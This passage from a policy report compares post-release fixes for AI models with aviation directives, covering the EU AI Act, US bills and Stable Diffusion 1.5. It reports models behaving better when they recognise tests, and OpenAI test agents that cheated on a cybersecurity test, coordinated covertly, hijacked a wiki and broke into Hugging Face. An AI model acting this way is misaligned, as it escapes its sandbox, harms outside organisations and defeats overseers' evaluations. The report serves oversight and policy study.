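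That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement. But the models' reasoning often included the belief that they might be being tested. The researchers showed that this belief reduced covert actions, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test and does so 4 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate will be:

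0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%

Real users, however, would experience a rate of 4 percent, assuming that the model doesn't mistake them for testers.

Models are already fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well do better.

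Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and behave better because of it. But other work suggests that the problem is widespread. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports test recognition in open models too, based on experiments with 37 of them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

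A regulator could reduce the problem by building its tests from real conversations and by measuring how often the fault occurs in use before and after the fix. NHTSA asked Tesla for comparable crash figures. The regulator can't measure the effect in use until the company releases the repaired model, so for a severe hazard it might want the company to release the model to a small share of users first.

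### Which kind of fix to order

The four main kinds of fix have quite different strengths.

| Fix | Speed | Depth | Side effects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fast; about 120 examples were enough in one GPT-4o experiment | Can nearly eliminate a behavior, but may only hide it in some contexts | Can change unrelated behavior, for better or worse | Sample answers, especially in contexts like the original fault |
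| Unlearning | Fast with ordinary methods, slow with distillation | Ordinary methods mostly hide knowledge; distillation removes much more | Worse answers to harmless questions on related topics | Retrain briefly and see whether the knowledge returns |
| External classifier | Fast; Anthropic had one for Fable 5 in under three weeks | None, since the model's weights stay the same | Blocks some harmless requests | Count the dangerous requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks |
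| Full retraining | Slowest and most expensive | Deepest for knowledge, if the filter catches the dangerous material | Can lose useful knowledge, and the new model may have new faults | Inspect the filtered data and repeat every safety test |

For an urgent hazard in a hosted model, a classifier is usually the best interim remedy, because the company can add it without changing the model and a regulator can measure how well it works. But Shilov and colleagues note that determined people can get around classifiers. For a severe hazard, the regulator should therefore also set a deadline for fixing the model itself. The FAA set no such deadline after the first 737 MAX crash, so the faulty software stayed in service.

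If the danger comes from knowledge stored in the model, the order could require distillation after unlearning, or retraining on filtered data if the hazard is serious enough to justify the cost. The regulator could then check the fix with Deeb and Roger's test, but it would need access to the weights or the help of an independent laboratory that has access. Nobody has an equally good test for behaviours such as deception. For those, fine-tuning is probably the most practical fix, but the regulator would have to keep monitoring the model in use.

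A classifier also works only while a company controls how people use the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier or fine-tune the copy until a suppressed behaviour returns.

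## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fixes to models that anyone can copy

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway released in October 2022 for anyone to download. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that the public dataset used to train it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The publisher withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. Runway took down the model's main download page in August 2024, but other people soon put copies back online.

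OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it controlled the weights, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. An order could have made Stable Diffusion 1.5 harder to find and kept businesses from using it, but it couldn't have fixed the copies on people's own computers. Developers therefore have to build in most of the protection before release, and they don't yet know how to stop a determined person from removing it.

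### The dataset and its cleaned version

The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset published by the nonprofit LAION. It consists of 5.8 billion captioned links to images on the web, rather than the images themselves. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) detected links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to LAION (2024), 1,008 of these links still worked. LAION complains that it learned of the finding from the press, one day before publication. It took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, and urged users to delete or clean their copies.

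Child protection groups keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. By comparing hashes, LAION found the suspect links without opening them. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million, and more than half were probably already dead.

LAION also gave people who still had the old dataset a way to repair it. They can compare their list of links with the new one and delete any that the new one lacks. LAION removed tens of millions of other links too, so the comparison doesn't reveal which of the deleted links led to abuse images. The instructions resemble a service bulletin in that they are sensible but nobody has to follow them.

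Cleaning the dataset didn't change models already trained on it. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child safety nonprofit Thorn, describes two ways a model can become able to produce child sexual abuse images. It can learn from abuse images directly, or it can combine what it learned from adult sexual images and from ordinary pictures of children. So few of the dataset's links led to abuse images that the second way may well matter more. If so, retraining on the cleaned dataset would not have been enough unless the developer also left out the adult images.

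### The copies that remained

On August 29, 2024, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it had not actively maintained. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay Harris co-wrote, reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month.

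Civitai, another download site, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, which are versions that others had trained further. It told Harris and his co-author that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By September 7, a community account had also put the model back on Hugging Face. A November 2025 copy of that account's Hugging Face page shows a figure of 2.36 million beside the model, apparently recent downloads. If both figures are monthly, downloads from the site had fallen by about 60 percent. The removal may have contributed to the drop, but many users had probably moved to newer models anyway.

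Derivatives are harder to deal with than copies. A site can recognize an exact copy by its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Thorn found that versions further trained on adult sexual images were the most popular tool in dark-web groups for making abuse images. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions. According to a Forbes article reprinted in the AI Incident Database, the Stanford report called for withdrawing every derivative that lacked proper safeguards, but somebody would have to find and test each one first.

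Aviation regulators don't have this problem, because a register names each airplane's owner, flying without complying with a directive is illegal, and an inspector can check the part. An airplane is also hard to use in secret, because it needs a runway, fuel and mechanics. By contrast, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a file of a few gigabytes that runs on a good home computer with no internet connection.

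### Aircraft designs that nobody supports

Runway's explanation makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 sound like an abandoned product, and aviation has rules for abandoned aircraft designs. Usually another company takes over the type certificate and its duties, as Boeing did with the MD-11. If no company does, the design is called an orphan.

Owners of aircraft with an orphaned design must still comply with American directives, because the duty falls on whoever operates the aircraft. The FAA can also issue new directives for the design. However, no company has to design the fix, so owners may have to propose one themselves as an alternative method of compliance. Section 44704 of title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA share the engineering data it holds without the certificate owner's consent. The certificate must normally have been inactive for at least three years, the FAA must have been unable to find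 the certificate's owner, and sharing the data must improve safety.

EASA is stricter. An orphaned aircraft can't have a standard certificate of airworthiness in Europe, though it may qualify for a restricted certificate or a permit to fly.

The American approach would add little for an open-weight model. Anyone can already download the weights and work on a fix, but nobody has to install it. The European approach is more useful because a regulator could let download sites and businesses offer an abandoned model only if some organization agreed to receive reports of harm and publish fixes. The account that restored Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists one team member, so whoever runs it might not want that responsibility.

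### Whom a corrective directive could bind

**The developer** could stop distributing the model, warn users and publish a repaired version, but it couldn't recall the old one. A regulator would also have to decide who the developer is. Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, building on work with a university group in Munich, and Stability AI paid for the computing. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it neither released nor maintained this version. For an aircraft, the type certificate names one responsible company in advance.

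**Download sites** are probably the best target, because a few of them supply most users. They could remove the model, block exact copies by their hashes and test popular derivatives. Hugging Face has acted on a report before, disabling access to an apparent copy of LAION-5B after Thorn pointed it out. But an order would have to cover all the large sites at once, because an order to one would mostly move the model to the others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them under pressure from payment companies.

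**Cloud hosts** run models for customers on their own computers, so they can screen requests and results as the developer of a hosted model would. In December 2023 404 Media reported that OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, had added a filter that blocked a request for a nude image. OctoML then dropped Civitai as a customer, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023). OctoML took both steps after press coverage, without an order from a regulator. An order could make every cloud host do the same, including DeepInfra, which has hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

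Businesses that build an open model into their products are the closest equivalent to airlines. A regulator could require them to install a fix or switch models, and to record which version they use, as aircraft owners record their compliance with directives. It could then inspect those records and test the product.

A directive would be hardest to enforce against individuals. The law can punish someone for making abuse images, but checking whether people have patched a model at home would mean searching private computers. Those using the model for abuse would also be the least likely to comply. A directive would therefore work best against casual misuse and careless businesses.

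### Protection built in before release

Stability AI says it filtered the training data for its later image models. But Thorn thinks better data would have had limited effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the hobbyists who trained it further had been equally careful. Protection for an open model therefore has to survive retraining by the people who download it.

This matters more as open language models improve. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues, citing research from 2024, put them six to twelve months behind hosted models. The best open models in late 2026 are Chinese and still trail by some months, so they can probably do much of what the best hosted models could earlier in the year. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, matched Claude Fable 5 on the fairly easy software flaws in Anthropic's tests. If a dangerous ability appears in a hosted model, a regulator may have less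 than a year before it appears in one that anyone can download.

Filtering the training data is the best-tested protection. The filtered biology models from O'Brien and colleagues withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens, but an attack of that size took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each processor. The researchers acknowledge that a longer attack would cost little more, and think that collecting good training text would be the harder part. The text and tests they borrowed from an earlier project had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

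The protection also survived retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, while a safeguard added after training was quickly undone. This matters because many people fine-tune open models for harmless reasons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident. But none of the defenses tested held up when the model was both retrained and given the relevant information in its prompt.

Two later studies tried to improve on this, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A history article that mentions a disease then loses only the medical passage. Their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can train a model to refuse to discuss a dangerous subject without teaching it that subject.

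Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the documents with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this protection took more retraining than undoing filtering alone, and the difference grew with model size, from three times as much in their smallest model to 20 times as much in their largest. The method also somewhat reduced knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

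| Study | Protection | Model size (weights) | Retraining it withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserving weights for one topic and deleting them | 254 million | 92 million tokens, the same as strict filtering |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much as unlearning; filtering documents withstood only 1.5 times as much |
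| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering documents and suppressing the topic during training | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different subjects, models and definitions of success. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 books, and around 0.01 percent of the model's training data. Protection that was very weak to begin with can still be weak after a twentyfold improvement. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also challenge the result for the 6.9-billion-weight models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that removing dangerous information doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

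A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a developer's word that it filtered the data. Before release, the regulator could have an independent laboratory try to retrain the model on a budget a serious attacker might have. If the model fails this test and the hazard is severe, the developer should keep the weights private, because no later directive could reach every copy.

### The case for open release

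Thiel could find the abuse images because LAION had published its list of links. LAION points out that outsiders can't check the datasets of companies that keep them secret, and some of those datasets may have the same problem. Openness also helps people test fixes. Rosati and colleagues could test the filtered biology models only because O'Brien and colleagues had released them.

Users can also make their own fixes and inspect other people's. When Harris and his co-author asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face recommended Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. A hospital could fine-tune an open model to correct a fault that matters only to hospitals, without waiting for the developer. And nobody can suddenly take the model away from people who depend on it, the way GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 were taken away from their users.

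These are good reasons to allow open release when the possible harm is moderate. They are weaker when it is severe, because the people who make and install fixes are mostly not the ones a regulator needs to worry about. An aircraft owner may also propose a different fix but can't fly until the FAA approves it, whereas the user of an open-weight model can leave the fault in place.

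## The European Commission's power to order mitigation of AI models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company reduce a serious danger in its AI model or take the model off the European market. This power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The power is the closest legal counterpart to an airworthiness directive, but the Commission does not appear to have used it yet.

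The first case for this power may be the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model-sharing site. The Act may not apply, because it exempts most testing of unreleased models, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers an agent that escapes from its test.

### What companies must report

The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

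Article 55, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to secure the models against attack. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The article requires only that they report "without undue delay", but most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report in the United States and 72 hours in Europe.

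OpenAI has filed one such report. In the spring of 2026 its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI filed it, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so promptly. He added that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

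### From a report to an order

The European Commission prefers to start with technical dialogues with the company. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and the formal powers as reserved for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

The first formal power is to demand documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. A request can follow a serious incident, or a complaint to the Commission from a business that builds products on a model and says the model's provider has broken the rules.

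Next, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do it. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this if the company's information was insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can prompt a systemic-risk evaluation.

Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for evaluators to be given a model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With the weights, evaluators could briefly retrain a copy to see whether supposedly deleted knowledge comes back. Without logs, the company couldn't train its next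 version to pass the evaluators' particular questions. On paper, the Commission is much better placed than the FAA was in 2008, when it relied on Boeing's account of the MD-11's bearings.

The order itself comes under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things the Commission "may request providers to" do, where necessary and appropriate:

1. Comply with the Act's general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation.
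2. "Implement mitigation measures", if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
3. Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a company for not complying. Only the second item depends on an evaluation, so read literally, the wording requires the Commission to evaluate a model before demanding a repair but not before demanding a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall.

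#### Commitments and fines

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

This could work well, because the company proposes the fix, as an aircraft manufacturer does. McDonnell Douglas also promised to fix the DC-10's cargo doors, but nothing required it to. Under the AI Act, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or the measures do not work. NHTSA uses recall queries for a similar purpose.

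*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

All of this could take months. In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. But it needs an initial finding that the company has probably broken the law. The FAA needs no such finding to ground an airplane, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93, which has no emergency procedure of its own.

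### How a mitigation order differs from a directive

An Article 93 mitigation order and an airworthiness directive work in basically the same way. A regulator finds a danger in a product already in use and imposes a binding duty to address it, and the company with the technical knowledge designs the remedy.

The Commission does not have to specify the technical fix, which is sensible because a model has no part to replace. If the Commission had handled the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic could have chosen between a new classifier, fine-tuning and a temporary withdrawal. But an order that leaves the choice of fix to the company needs to set a measurable result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers in a defined test and a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse. Article 93 does not require the Commission to include either.

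A mitigation order also binds only the provider that receives it. This may be enough for a hosted model, but the order would not require businesses running their own copies of an open-weight model to install the repaired version.

A Commission order to one provider wouldn't apply to other companies whose models have the same fault. The FAA can cover several designs with one directive, as it did with airliner floors, but the Commission would have to repeat the process for each provider. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to publish an order, so a competitor might not learn that its own model needed checking.

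The threshold for a mitigation order is also higher. A directive can address one cracked part that endangers one type of airplane, while a mitigation order requires a systemic risk across the Union. The flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might not have qualified, despite ChatGPT's huge number of users.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best outside account of the break-in comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

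The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

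OpenAI had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face. Its technical report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The Commission couldn't have ordered a fix in July because its enforcement powers began about three weeks after the break-in. However, the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025.

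Anthropic had a similar failure that summer, when one of its models got into the systems of three outside organizations during testing. The Commission could not cover both companies in one mitigation order, even though they shared a problem.

#### The Commission's questions

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Virkkunen said the first requests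 had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Commission can at least question these providers together.

On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The experts warned that leading companies had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings under the procedural rules lead toward a fine, so the Commission would also have to use Article 93 if it wanted the companies to change how they contain their agents.

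OpenAI has already published a plan that could serve as a fix, covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI could offer the plan as a commitment, and the Commission could make it binding. Inspectors would also find it easier to check whether a test environment is sealed than whether retraining has removed a model's tendency to cheat.

### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

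First, the Commission must show that the Act applies. Article 2(8), reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Another clause exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's preamble, on a Future of Life Institute site, says the law should not undermine research and development.

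Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks this settles the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. OpenAI's account supports his view. The company says the main model behind the break-in was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

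A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Act's text partly supports this position. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI didn't set out to test its agents on Hugging Face.

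On a third reading, whether the Act applies depends on what the agents were doing. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a model to work internally, even if the company never sells it. On this view, experiments and training before that point remain exempt. This reading would therefore support the Commission's authority over agents that OpenAI already used to write its code, but not clearly over agents taking a test.

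Scannell's reading seems better for the unreleased model. The Commission would have a stronger case if any other model that took part was already on the market, or if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessments for its released models left out dangers from its research. As a matter of policy, the official is surely right that a company shouldn't escape responsibility for hacking outsiders by calling it a test. Aviation regulators don't have this gap, because a prototype needs its own permission before it flies. Withdrawal or recall makes little sense for a model that no customer has, so a power designed for products on the market is poorly suited to this danger even if the Commission wins the argument.

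### Investigating without assigning blame

In aviation, the people who investigate an accident are separate from those who punish anyone for it. The NTSB looks for causes but can't fine an airline, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The idea is that people will speak more openly if investigators aren't building a case against them.

The AI Office receives incident reports and may also help build the case for a fine. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, but it doesn't rule out using the report's contents in a later case, so a company's lawyers will probably still advise writing as little as possible.

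METR has proposed a system closer to the aviation model, in which companies would systematically log incidents of misbehavior and investigate the worst ones in depth to learn what drove the agents and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it, The Decoder reports. The Hugging Face investigation was an early trial of the idea.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also objected to that trial, criticizing OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the same access as the NTSB, with that access required by law if companies refuse. This seems right, because the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to examine a wreck. Access to the original data matters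 even more with AI agents, since 7 percent of the transcripts METR's team examined were spoofed, according to noze.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead wants the law to make companies publish the records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check the company's account, and other developers could look for the same fault. But attackers might also learn useful techniques from the records, and a company that must publish everything has a reason to keep fewer records.

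Protecting companies from blame is a problem if they were careless. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, and the organizations its agents attacked have a fair claim to know that and to sue over it. Aviation handles this by letting courts gather their own evidence. That approach works partly because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its agent escaped. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that reporting should be mandatory because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious incidents. A regulator could therefore protect what a company tells investigators but still fine it heavily for failing to report.

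## American proposals for oversight of AI models after release

No federal law in the United States lets a regulator order a company to reduce a danger in a released AI model, as the EU's AI Act does. Three states have passed laws covering the most advanced models, and members of Congress have proposed several federal bills. The federal bills deal mostly with blocking or stopping a dangerous model, as the Commerce Department in effect did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and less with ordering a repair and checking that it worked.

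### A certificate modeled on the FAA's

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for certifying AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A new federal regulator would have to authorize any training run above a high computing threshold. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on safety requirements and a set of tests for each. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results and repeat some of the tests itself, with full access to the model.

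A model that passed would get two documents. One of them, the deployment card, would state the conditions under which the company may offer the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. The card could also include emergency shutdown procedures and security rules for data centers.

The "instructions for continued safety", adapted from the FAA's instructions for continued airworthiness, would apply after release. The company and the regulator would periodically retest the model using the best available methods for drawing out its abilities. Retesting matters because new software built around a model can let it do things it couldn't do at release, even if its weights stay the same. The company would also report harmful incidents, and inspectors would visit its sites.

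The certificate would not need regular renewal, which the plan explains by the speed of AI progress. It contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews data on approved drugs every six to 12 months. Presumably developers would replace most models before a renewal came due, though some, such as GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion 1.5, have stayed in use for a long time. An aircraft's type certificate doesn't need renewal either, and it matters more that somebody keeps looking for faults and can get them fixed.

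#### Fine-tuning to fix a danger

The plan is stricter about fine-tuning before approval than after. If a company fine-tunes a model while the regulator is reviewing it, the company must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. If it fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem, it must notify the regulator but can generally keep the model running. Depending on how much the model has changed, the company or the regulator would then repeat a sample of the tests.

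Letting the model run is sensible, because a company that had to shut down its service for every safety fix would make fewer of them. But a small random sample can easily miss a new fault. Suppose a model passed 200 tests before release, and fine-tuning makes it fail two of them. If the regulator repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the failures is:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199) ≈ 19%

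Even if the regulator repeated 100 tests, it would miss both failures about a quarter of the time. The plan notes that automated tests can take few resources to repeat, so the regulator might as well repeat all of those and sample only the tests that need expert staff. It should also add tests close to the original fault.

If an inspection finds that a company is breaking the conditions of its certificate, the regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate. The plan doesn't develop an equivalent of the airworthiness directive, which would let the regulator require a repair without revoking the certificate.

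### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The first, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified model.

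After release, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

California defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, probably wouldn't count on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GPT-4o's flattery almost certainly wouldn't count under any category.

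SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a developer to mitigate a risk it finds in a released model, but it does create an indirect duty. The developer must publish a framework describing how it applies mitigations and responds to critical incidents, and must follow that framework. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances and then left it running, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

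SB 53 makes a company's voluntary commitments enforceable, which would have helped with the DC-10's cargo doors, but it lets the company decide how much to commit to. The company's framework could say merely that managers will review a danger and decide what to do, and the company can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law also does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to order a fix.

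These laws may stay important even if Congress acts. A federal draft from June 2026 would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out its law to matter elsewhere in the country and abroad.

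### The three main federal bills

The best short comparison of the bills is *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

**The FRONTIER Act** began as part of that June draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and the largest would need checks by government-licensed outside verifiers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version from Trahan's office, gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore bring a fine of $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

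The July version would also require a new public report whenever a developer deploys a substantially modified model. A large repair would presumably count, so outsiders would learn something about it. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, it contains no binding federal safety standards.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. It too relies on outside verifiers. Schiff's September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

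**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight too. That power could be useful after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI urgently needed to fix how it supervised its agents.

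### The July shutdown bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

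A bipartisan bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

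That decision would matter a lot for open-weight models, which a developer can't switch off once other people have copies. Unless the agency exempted open models, the bill could stop American companies from releasing the weights of any model it covers.

### What each bill would let the government order

The bills differ most in how well they would deal with a model that is already in use.

| Bill | Who decides | What the government could do | Models already released |
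|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department regulator, with licensed outside verifiers | Block a dangerous model | Developers report incidents and, in the July version, publish a new report after a substantial change |
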